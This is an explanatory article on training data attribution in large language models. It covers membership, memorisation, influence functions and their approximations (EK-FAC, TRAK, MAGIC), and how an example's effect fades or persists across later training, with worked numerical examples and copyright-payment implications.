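# How far a trained model's dependence on particular data persists, fades and can be measured

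## What it means for a model to depend on a piece of data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers create it through training, a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until it predicts a very large collection of existing text well, rather than by writing rules for the predictions. Whatever the finished model can do therefore comes in some way from that collection. Training data attribution is the field of research that estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. These estimates matter to authors who want payment for the use of their work and to people trying to establish why a model produced something harmful. But a model can "depend" on a text in several senses, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

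### How training turns text into weights

Engineers call a model's adjustable numbers weights, or parameters, and a modern model has billions of them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training sets them. A new network starts with random weights and produces nothing meaningful. Training exposes it to examples, measures its performance on them and adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction improves that performance. The aim is generalisation, meaning good performance on text outside the training collection.

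The measure of performance is the loss. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss there is −log *p*: about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which records how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction:

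θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old; B)

Here θ stands for the weights, B for the batch of examples processed together, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The step combines the effects of all the examples in the batch, and the resulting weights contain no record of which example moved which weight. Each later gradient also depends on the weights that earlier steps produced, so an example affects the final model partly by changing the effects of all later examples.

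Developers begin with pretraining, a long training run on general text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given step, and researchers use these to compare a model with earlier versions of itself.

Pretraining uses most documents once or a few times, mainly because there is so much text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, and a single pass over that much text can use all the available computing power. Repetition can also do harm. *Hubble* cites earlier experiments in which performance dropped significantly when repeated data made up more than 3% of the corpus, and developers commonly remove duplicates before training. A second pass is more feasible with less text. *Scalable Influence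 and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes training that went twice through a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Even when training uses a document only once, its content may appear many times, because other pages quote it, paraphrase it or copy it with small changes.

### Four relations between a text and a model

*Membership* means that a text was in the training set, and later training cannot change this. Determining membership requires a rule for when two texts count as the same. Researchers usually compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens.

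*Memorisation* means that the model can reproduce the text word for word, or nearly so. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define it more carefully. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They distinguish this from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to generate the copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model generates one whatever the user intended. On their account, memorisation happens during training and is present whether or not anyone prompts for the text. Experimenters mostly use a narrower test, in which they give the model the words that precede a passage and check whether its most probable continuation is the passage itself.

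*Influence* means that the model would behave differently if the text had been absent, or had carried a different weight in training. Because training involves random choices, a proper definition averages over many runs. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, write the influence of a training example *x* on a target text *t* as

I(x ⇒ t) = (average loss on *t* of models trained without *x*) − (average loss on *t* of models trained with *x*)

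A positive value means that *x* helps the model predict *t*. When *x* and *t* are the same text, the quantity is called self-influence.

*Resemblance* means that an output looks like the text. It is a relation between two strings, so a computer can check its simplest form, word-for-word matching, without using the model's weights. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches the full training data of the OLMo open models, several trillion tokens, for word-for-word matches with a response. The search takes 4.5 seconds on average.

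### A phone number and a common fact

Suppose that only one web page in a training corpus gives a particular plumber's phone number, while thousands give the diameter of the Moon, about 3,475 kilometres. The four relations hold to quite different degrees.

| Relation | Phone number on one page | Fact on thousands of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Yes, through one document | Yes, through thousands |
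| Memorisation | Possible, but usually absent | The model knows the fact, though seldom any one page's wording |
| Influence of a single page | Decisive if the model reproduces the number | Close to zero |
| Resemblance of a matching output | Points to one page | Points to thousands |

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) provide direct evidence on phone numbers in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They checked by hand 483 items of personal information in the Pile, the corpus used to train the open Pythia models, and prompted those models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced between 3% and 5% of the phone numbers exactly, compared with about 20% of the email addresses. The phone number percentages are based on only a handful of successes. Some of the numbers may also occur more than once in the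 corpus, so the rate for a number that appears only once could well be lower. Area codes were correct about five times as often as whole numbers, but a model might infer some of them from the name of a town in the text, without having retained any of the number itself.

Privacy researchers call a string *k*-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training examples. Memorisation is more worrying when *k* is low, which *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) illustrates by contrasting a name and phone number from a few documents with a word that occurs everywhere. Corpus size also matters. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without inserted texts, and found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

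If the model reproduces the plumber's number, the page almost certainly caused it, because a model trained without the page would have to guess the digits. The page may still have some influence on a model that fails to reproduce the number, because effects too weak for reproduction can be measured in the loss. In one of Wei and colleagues' larger models, Wikipedia passages inserted four times had significantly lower loss than passages left out, while a difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at sixteen copies.

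The Moon's diameter is the opposite case. The model answers correctly and the pages stating the diameter were all in its training data, but removing any one of them would change almost nothing because the others teach the same thing. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) notes more generally that most individual training examples have insignificant influence because models learn patterns that many examples share. The exceptions are examples with rare information.

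Meeus and colleagues measured how near-duplicates affect a record's self-influence and its memorisation. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. For 100 of the questions, they included five versions of the answer: the original and four that differed from it by one token. Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records (0.50 against 1.41), but the model's answers scored about five times as high for overlap with their text, on a standard measure. Ranking the records by self-influence alone would therefore have rated those the model reproduced most closely as the least memorised.

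A model can also reproduce a sequence that does not appear in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. With stricter filters, which also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments explain many of the completions that remained after deletion, and others were simply predictable, such as counting sequences. Liu and colleagues reserve "extraction" for completions confirmed to be in the training data. The large drop under the stricter filters suggests that most long reproductions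 do have a source somewhere in the corpus, but the experiment undermines the inference from a successful completion to one particular document.

### What shaped an output and what supports it

If someone asks a model for the source of its answer about the Moon's diameter, the request could mean two things, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the output. The source need not have been in the training data, and it would also serve for another model that gave the same answer. Contributive attribution looks for training sources that shaped the output, judging each source's influence against a model trained without it.

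Worledge and colleagues add that even the contributive question has more than one form. Suppose a model trained without a page answers "3,475,000 metres", which is the same claim as before. On a test of meaning, the page contributed nothing, although the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot. If the model instead answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", it no longer makes the specific claim, so the page did contribute.

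The links that chatbots attach to their answers are mostly corroborative, meaning that they point to sources that support the answer. Many systems retrieve web pages or files while composing a response and cite them. Creative Commons' article *Attribution in the Age of AI* (July 2026), though broadly optimistic about attribution, concedes that these citations do not establish that a listed source caused the output. A model may have drawn on other retrieved pages, or on its training, and cited only one page.

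The two kinds of attribution also pick out different documents in practice. Chang and colleagues used several thousand factual prompts to compare a gradient-based method, applied to an 8-billion-parameter model, with BM25, an older technique that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that moved the model towards the right answer. Many of those passages did not contain the fact; for instance, they reinforced the type of answer a question calls for, or gave the model more exposure to a name. The two sets of passages grew more alike with larger models and more training data, so the gap may be narrower in today's largest systems. Where it persists, a scheme that pays for influence would reward different people from one that pays for publishing the fact.

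### Removing, reweighting and replacing

Chang and colleagues could not feasibly retrain their model without each passage in turn, so they trained the finished model for one extra step on each passage and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. This measures the effect of a little more training on a passage at the end, not how the model would have behaved if it had never been trained on that passage.

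Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, set out three such questions. Let *f* be some measure of the model's behaviour:

- Removing a document *z* asks for f(θ without z) − f(θ), taking account of the randomness of training.
- Reweighting asks for the slope ∂f/∂ε at ε = 0, where the document counts 1 + ε times in training. This is the effect of a very small change in emphasis.
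- Replacing a mixture asks for f(θ under mixture w′) − f(θ under mixture w), where *w* and *w′* are different proportions of, say, encyclopaedias, computer code and news.

Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1, so extending the slope to that point predicts the effect of leaving it out. Influence functions estimate the effect of removal in roughly this way, without retraining. The prediction is accurate only if behaviour changes nearly linearly between full weight and none. Matlin and colleagues write that an estimate for one action "does not license another".

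Removing one page that states the Moon's diameter, or giving that page slightly more weight, has almost no effect on the model's answer. But replacing the training mixture with one that contains no reference works and no astronomy could leave the model unable to answer. Adding up the effects of thousands of single pages would give a total close to zero, even though the answer depends entirely on those pages as a group. A document's past contribution is also a poor guide to its future value, since a document that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it.

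### The European Parliament briefing

In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a policy briefing requested by the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, Brando (2025) holds that training on protected works creates "persistent functional dependencies" on them. Brando, who works at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and does not write on behalf of the Parliament, compares a model to a rubber sheet stretched in many dimensions, on which each training point exerts a small pull. Every output is a point on the finished sheet, so it depends on all the pulls together. According to Brando, current models offer no reliable way to trace or quantify how a given output depends on a given work.

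The briefing gives three causes of this "traceability gap". Training draws its batches at random, so the result depends on the particular sequence of batches. Each weight combines contributions from many examples. And developers have not built these systems to assign credit to sources. Brando nonetheless calls the gap a contingent technical challenge, solvable in principle with sustained research, and recommends that pay schemes consider more than literal copying.

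Few researchers dispute that tracing is currently hard. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as "still largely unsolved", and adds that common facts such as "grass is green" do not need it. Creative Commons reports that estimates of training contributions can be fairly accurate for small models but quickly become unreliable as models grow. It bases its optimism more on retrieval and better record-keeping. Whether the gap can close is less clear than its briefing suggests. More computing power and better records would help establish what happens when a page is missing, but they would not settle how to divide credit among thousands of pages when any one of them could be missing without effect. Somebody would have to choose a rule for dividing it.

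The final weights are, almost by definition, a function of everything used in training, but that doesn't mean each text still makes a noticeable difference. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of a training run, the final model had not memorised them. The texts might still influence the model even if it can't reproduce them, but we can't tell how much from the rubber sheet analogy.

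If an obligation rests on a model's continuing dependence on a work, and is meant to last as long as the model and its successors are in use, that dependence must both persist and be measurable. Suppose a novelist is to receive a share of revenue in proportion to what a novel contributes. If the contribution persists but nobody can measure it, there is no basis for setting the share. The payer could instead divide a pool among all the works in the dataset, which is one of Brando's suggestions, but then a novel that made no difference to the model would earn the same as one that did. If the contribution is measurable but fades, a score from one checkpoint may be wrong after the next round of fine-tuning, and somebody has to measure again or let the payments lapse. Accountability for a harmful output raises the same difficulty, because the link between document and output has to hold in the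 version of the model that produced the harm.

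## Estimating the effect of removing a training example

The most direct way to measure the influence of a training example is to train the model again without it and compare the two models. The difference is the example's leave-one-out effect. Let *q* be the query, meaning the output or test text that someone wants to explain, and let L(q; θ) be the loss on *q* of a model with weights θ. If training on all *n* examples gives the weights θ̂, and training on all of them except *z* gives θ₋z, then

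leave-one-out effect of *z* on *q* = L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ̂)

As before, a positive value means the example helped. Scoring every example this way takes *n* extra training runs, which is impractical for a large language model. Attribution methods therefore use a single run to estimate the result of retraining. Researchers can check these estimates by retraining, but mostly on small models or with small amounts of data.

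### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s to study how much one observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. It estimates the effect of removing a training example by extrapolating from the effect of slightly changing the example's weight. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives a full derivation, which follows with a small change of notation.

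Let *z* count 1 + ε times in training, so that ε = 0 changes nothing and ε = −1 removes it. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the *n* training examples. Training now looks for the weights θ(ε) that minimise

R(θ) + (ε/n) · L(z; θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

∇R(θ(ε)) + (ε/n) · ∇L(z; θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that gives

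H · dθ/dε + (1/n) · ∇L(z; θ̂) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

dθ/dε = −(1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

Removing *z* means going from ε = 0 to ε = −1. If the weights kept moving at the same rate all the way, they would shift by (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂). Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the query's loss turns it into a predicted change in the loss:

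L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ̂) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out, and ∇L(z; θ̂) describes the pull lost when *z* is removed. The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights then move, which is a long way in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and very little where it rises steeply. The query's gradient determines how much that movement matters for *q*.

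### A model that outputs a mean

In a simple example, a model has a single weight θ and outputs θ for every input. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on a number *x* is ½(θ − x)². The weight that minimizes the total loss is the mean, 5. Removing the 9 lowers the mean to 3, so the output changes by −2.

In the formula, the gradient of the loss on 9 is θ − x = 5 − 9 = −4, the curvature is 1, and *n* is 3. The predicted change is therefore −4/3, or about −1.33, which is a third smaller in magnitude than the real change.

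The estimate falls short because it assumes a constant slope, while the true slope changes. If the 9 counts 1 + ε times, the exact output is (15 + 9ε)/(3 + ε). Its slope is 4/3 at ε = 0 but grows as ε falls towards −1, because the total weight on all the numbers is also falling. In a larger dataset, a single number makes up less of the total weight, so the slope changes less. The table shows the effect of removing a single 9 from data with one, ten or a hundred copies of each number.

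| Numbers in the dataset | Actual change | Predicted change | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.0000 | −1.3333 | 33% |
| 30 | −0.1379 | −0.1333 | 3.3% |
| 300 | −0.01338 | −0.01333 | 0.33% |

A language model has billions of training tokens, so this particular error hardly matters for a single document. The trouble lies elsewhere.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the slope of the loss is zero. Developers usually stop training a neural network before that, so the equation that the rest of the derivation depends on doesn't hold. The derivation also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. In neural networks, the loss is flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, and curves downwards in others, where dividing by the negative curvature would reverse the predicted movement.

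The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and then add a small positive number, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the undamped formula multiplies an example's gradient by 1,000. Damping of 0.1 reduces that factor to about 10.

These repairs make the formula usable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae and colleagues worked out the new target in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). As Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, the formula applied to a neural network approximates the proximal Bregman response function rather than leave-one-out retraining. Roughly, this function describes how a finished model's weights adjust when the emphasis on one example changes, with penalties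 for changing the model's predictions on its training data and for moving far from the original weights. That may suit a developer who is debugging the model, but it is weaker support for an author's claim that the model would have been worse without a certain book, because that claim concerns a model that never saw the book.

### Approximations for large models

Even the repaired formula takes far too much computation to evaluate directly. In a model with a billion weights, the gradient for each example has a billion entries and the Hessian has a billion times a billion. Most practical methods first multiply each gradient by a random matrix to turn it into a much shorter list of numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that this roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Software can then store one short list per training example and reuse it for every later query. The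 main methods differ mostly in how they treat curvature.

*Gradient similarity* ignores curvature. The score is the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient, or the cosine of the angle between them, so it is high when a training step on the example would also reduce the loss on the query. A well-known version, TracIn, adds up these products over several checkpoints. The method takes little compute, but it can overstate or understate how much a direction contributes. For example, if a model has two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the example and the query both have a gradient of 1 for each weight, the influence formula gives (0.1 + 10)/n. Nearly all of that comes from the weight with low curvature, whereas both weights contribute equally to gradient similarity.

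*EK-FAC* keeps much more of the curvature by using the structure of a network's layers. At each token, a layer's gradient is the product of two shorter lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The method estimates one matrix from the inputs and another from the output gradients, then combines them as if the inputs and output gradients were statistically independent. It also ignores interactions between layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 34 million between them. EK-FAC differs from the simpler K-FAC by making another pass over the training data to correct the curvature estimates.

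*TRAK* treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. This gives a much simpler kind of model, whose input features are the shortened gradients and for which the influence formula works well. TRAK averages its scores over several trained models or checkpoints.

*LoGra* saves memory at an earlier stage. It shortens a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before multiplying them, so the computer never has to build the full gradient. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for attribution, uses the same method and shortens the inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers each. The layer in the example above therefore contributes 4,096 numbers per training example instead of nearly 17 million.

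*TrackStar* is the gradient-based method that Chang and colleagues compared with keyword search. It estimates curvature from the shortened gradients themselves, gives less weight to directions that dominate across the queries, and rescales every gradient to the same length. Without the rescaling, a few examples with huge gradients can rank highest for every query. But the rescaled score always lies between −1 and 1 and no longer estimates how much the loss would change. Its ranking may be enough for a researcher looking for relevant documents, but dividing money in proportion to influence also requires the size of each example's effect.

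All of these methods require preparation. According to *Traceprop* (2026), building the store of gradients for a finished model takes one or two extra passes over the training set and often uses more compute than the fine-tuning. The paper proposes collecting the gradients during training, which already computes the quantities needed to construct them.

The results also depend on which layers are used and how their scores are combined, neither of which the formula specifies. To save computing time, researchers often use only some of a model's layers, and earlier work had recommended the first ones. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested this advice in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, using models with up to 7 billion weights. They added errors to the training data for eight language tasks, fine-tuned the models, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores and fine-tuned again.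 Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than scores from the first layers, and ranking or voting across layers often beat the standard practice of averaging. Two auditors could therefore apply nominally the same method to the same model and rank its training data differently.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

Researchers often compare methods using the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random subset of the training data, retrain the model and record its loss on a query. They also predict that loss by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples. After repeating this for many subsets, they calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses and average it over queries. A score of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its predictions were no better than chance. Only the order counts, so a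 method whose predictions are all ten times too small can still score 1.

By this measure the approximations do poorly on neural networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and removed random 1% subsets of the data. The best earlier method they tested scored 0.25. TRAK and EK-FAC also gave predictions of the wrong order of magnitude, which had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph as the real losses.

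MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, does not assume that training reaches a minimum. It treats the training run as one long calculation whose inputs include a weight for every example, and computes exactly how the result changes with each of those weights. This requires fixing the starting point, the order of the data and all other random choices, so that the same data always produce the same model. MAGIC works backwards through the run, starting with the gradient of the query's loss at the model's final weights. For the last training step, it computes how much each example in the batch affected the loss, and how the loss depends on the model's weights just before that step. It uses the second result to do the same for the previous step, and continues back to the start of training.

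The model with one weight illustrates this too. Suppose it starts at 0, is trained on 2, 4 and 9 once each in that order, and moves halfway towards each number. Its weight goes from 0 to 1, then to 2.5, then to 5.75. Working backwards, the last step moved the weight by 3.25, so the 9 has an influence of 3.25 on the final output. The 4 moved the weight by 1.5, but the last step halved that effect, leaving 0.75. The 2 moved the weight by 1, and the two later steps each halved that effect, leaving 0.25. Retraining without any one of the numbers changes the final output by exactly these amounts. The influence formula would give different answers because it describes a model that has settled at the mean, and this model has not.

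In a real training run, the backward calculation needs the weights at every step, and storing them all would take far too much space. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solve this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves the weights at a few points and recreates the ones in between by rerunning parts of the training. For a run of 1,000 steps, repeatedly divided into ten segments, it stores about 30 sets of weights instead of 1,000, but has to run the training about four times.

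A harder problem is that ordinary training often responds erratically to tiny changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact slopes of standard training routines were often infinite or otherwise useless, so they had to redesign the routines to respond more smoothly. Ilyas and Engstrom mention the simpler workaround of training for a few hundred steps and treating the resulting weights as the starting point. The scores then cover only the data used after that point.

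With these precautions, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open language model with about 2 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. On this task MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's scores fell as the removed subsets grew from 1% to 20% of the data, because even an exact slope predicts less accurately further from the starting point.

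These results suggest that attribution methods have failed on neural networks largely because they computed the slope badly. It is less clear how far the success extends, because the Gemma result concerns fine-tuning data, not the much larger pretraining corpus. The scores also apply to only one training run, because the random choices are fixed, but averaging over several runs would give a more general answer.

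### Sharing the cost among queries

MAGIC needs a separate pass back through the training run for every query, and Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But those two methods can reuse their stored gradients for later queries with little extra computation, whereas MAGIC would need a million passes to attribute a million chatbot answers.

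*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure the influence of every training example on any weighted sum of queries. Chen and colleagues choose a limited number of sums, run a pass for each and use the results to estimate the influence on each query. They present two algorithms. MAGE is designed to recover the influence values as closely as possible, while SPELL gives every query equal importance and is designed to achieve a high linear datamodeling score. Chen and colleagues tested SPELL on 500 queries, with an image classifier and with a language model of 92 million weights that they fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. The table gives SPELL's scores for the removal of 1% of the data.

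| Backward passes for 500 queries | Image classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50, with SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, with SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, with MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a tenth as many passes thus reduces accuracy by well over half. SPELL still does better than using each of the 50 passes for a single query and estimating the other 450 queries from those results, a simpler approach that scored 0.22 and 0.27. For now, accurate attribution is practical only for a few important outputs.

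All the methods so far, including MAGIC, predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the effects of removing each one alone, and this sum can be wrong. In the first version of the mean example, removing the 4 alone raises the output by 0.5 and removing the 9 alone lowers it by 2, which adds up to −1.5. Removing both leaves only the 2, so the real change is −3. The same error occurs with the thousands of web pages that state the Moon's diameter. The linear datamodeling score captures little of this error because a random 1% of the data seldom contains all the copies of anything, so it is a poor test for non-random groups such as an author's collected works or every page that repeats a false claim.

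Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, makes this criticism and proposes a method to address it. The influence function uses only the slope of the model's behaviour with respect to the example weights. Gunn's method also estimates higher-order terms, which describe how the slope changes as examples are removed and how examples interact. It differentiates the training run along many random combinations of the example weights and stores the results, which can then be used for any query and any small set of removed examples. Gunn proves that the method can make the prediction error as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, a condition called stability.

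Apart from logarithmic factors, the computing and storage needed for preparation grow with the square of the accuracy, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much of both. Gunn checked the stability condition only in a minimal set of experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model, and it is not yet known whether the condition holds for large models.

### Tests on language-model pretraining

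Most of the results above come from fine-tuning or image classification. They don't show that the methods would work well in pretraining, where the corpus is much larger and many documents contain the same information.

The best evidence that influence scores identify pretraining data that matter comes from a study of grammar that Dai and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained five language models with 67 million weights on sentences from Wikipedia, and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "themselves" in place of "herself". For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by influence. Leaving aside sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, they removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. Including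 comparison groups, they retrained 270 models.

Removing the influential sentences always lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by keyword search. Removing those for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on other phenomena by 0.3, so they were not simply good training material in general.

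This is strong evidence about groups of 60,000 sentences but much weaker evidence about any single sentence, because a few thousand of the 60,000 could have caused most of the damage. Dai and colleagues also point out that they did not test whether the scores predict the size of the damage.

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC could find the sentences that had taught a model a grammatical phenomenon or a fact. They trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and trained further models on the same data without the sentences that showed certain phenomena or stated certain facts. If the full model learned something that the filtered model did not, the missing sentences had probably taught it. They then used each method to search for those sentences among about 5 million candidates. To isolate the property in question,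 they ranked each candidate by its influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one.

On average, the target sentences received higher scores than others, but the top ten for each query were less reliable. With the largest models, for sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the target, but for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", no more than 30% did. For facts, the best figures were 35% with a general corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

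Some of the apparent misses may not be errors. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, sentences containing the phenomenon made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and under 19% for all but one phenomenon, yet removing influential sentences that lacked it still harmed the model. Sindlinger and colleagues found that many of the unexpected sentences had a related construction. A model might learn to write "the boy hurt himself" partly from "the boy hurt his knee". But Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the highest-scoring sentences, so we can't tell from their results which sentences were indirect evidence and which were mistakes.

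The results for facts are harder to defend. In the models trained on Wikipedia, most of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris without France. Only 19% mentioned both. Other comparisons with BM25, the keyword-ranking technique, have also been disappointing. Besides the one by Chang and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which BM25 beat TracIn, and a study that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. In that study, documents supporting the right answer were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

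In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, the influence methods did better than BM25 on facts, but much of that advantage came from the test's design. Subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence leaves BM25, a keyword search method, little to match except the name of the right answer. When they ranked candidates using the correct sentence alone, BM25 improved substantially. A keyword search is therefore still the sensible place to start for finding where a fact appears in the training data, though it can't establish whether the passages it finds changed the model.

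OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, appears to be the largest language model on which anyone has checked influence scores against retraining. In September 2026 Liu, Zhou and colleagues continued its pretraining on 512 short sequences, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. They compared the scores from several methods with the resulting changes in loss on 64 other sequences, and did the same for two smaller models. On the smallest, GPT-2, a method that follows each example's effect through the remaining training steps reached a rank correlation of 0.845, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833, and took less time.

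The continued training used about 65,000 tokens in 16 steps, whereas pretraining such a model takes trillions of tokens. The experiment therefore tested how well the methods explain a small addition to a finished model, not how the model acquired its abilities. Influence scores are much easier to compute than to check. The same software library can compute them for a model with 110 billion weights on four processors, but no one seems to have compared them with retraining at that size.

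## How later training strengthens or erases an example's effect

In the experiment on OLMo-3-7B, no sequence had more than 15 training steps after it. A document early in pretraining may have more than 100,000, and each of those steps can shrink, preserve or enlarge the document's effect on the weights.

Trajectory-specific influence takes account of these later steps. It is the effect of removing an example from the particular training step that used it, while the starting weights, the other examples and their order stay the same. Hara and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019, and Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, developed it for language models. Let θ_T be the final weights, and θ′_T the final weights of a run in which step *s* leaves out *z*. Then

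trajectory-specific influence of *z* on *q* = L(q; θ′_T) − L(q; θ_T)

A positive value again means the example helped. The value is specific to one step of one run, so two copies of the same page can have different influence.

### Following an effect from step to step

Computing this exactly would mean rerunning the training from step *s* for every example, so researchers estimate it. The example's share of the gradient step at *s* is −η_s · ∇L(z; θ_s). Without *z*, the weights therefore end that step displaced by

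δ = η_s · ∇L(z; θ_s)

Both runs then train on the same batches, but from slightly different weights, so their gradients also differ slightly. If H_k is the Hessian of the batch's loss at step *k*, the gradients differ by about H_k δ. The step therefore changes the displacement to

δ − η_k H_k δ = (I − η_k H_k) δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ as it is. Every later step multiplies the displacement in the same way. At the end, the query's gradient converts what remains into a change in loss:

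influence ≈ ∇L(q; θ_T)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) · η_s ∇L(z; θ_s)

The last factor is the example's immediate effect on the weights. The product in the middle is what all the later steps did to that effect, and the first factor is how much the remainder matters for the behaviour in question. (The formula assumes that a batch's loss is the sum of its examples' losses. If it is their average, the last factor is divided by the batch size.)

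The earlier model that moved halfway towards each number is a simple case, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 1. Each later step halved earlier effects because it multiplied them by 1 − 0.5.

### Sharp and flat directions

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature never changes. In a direction with curvature λ, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.1λ.

| Curvature | Multiplier per step | Left after 50 steps | Left after 10,000 steps |
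|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5% | Practically nothing |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 99.5% | 37% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.001 | 1.0001 | 100.5% | 272% |

The effect halves about every 7 steps in the first direction and about every 6,900 steps in the second. A single example usually moves the weights in many directions, so its effect can fade in some and last in others. If one query depends only on the first direction and another only on the second, after 50 steps the example has almost no influence on the first query and almost all of its original influence on the second. A single percentage therefore can't describe how much the model still depends on that example.

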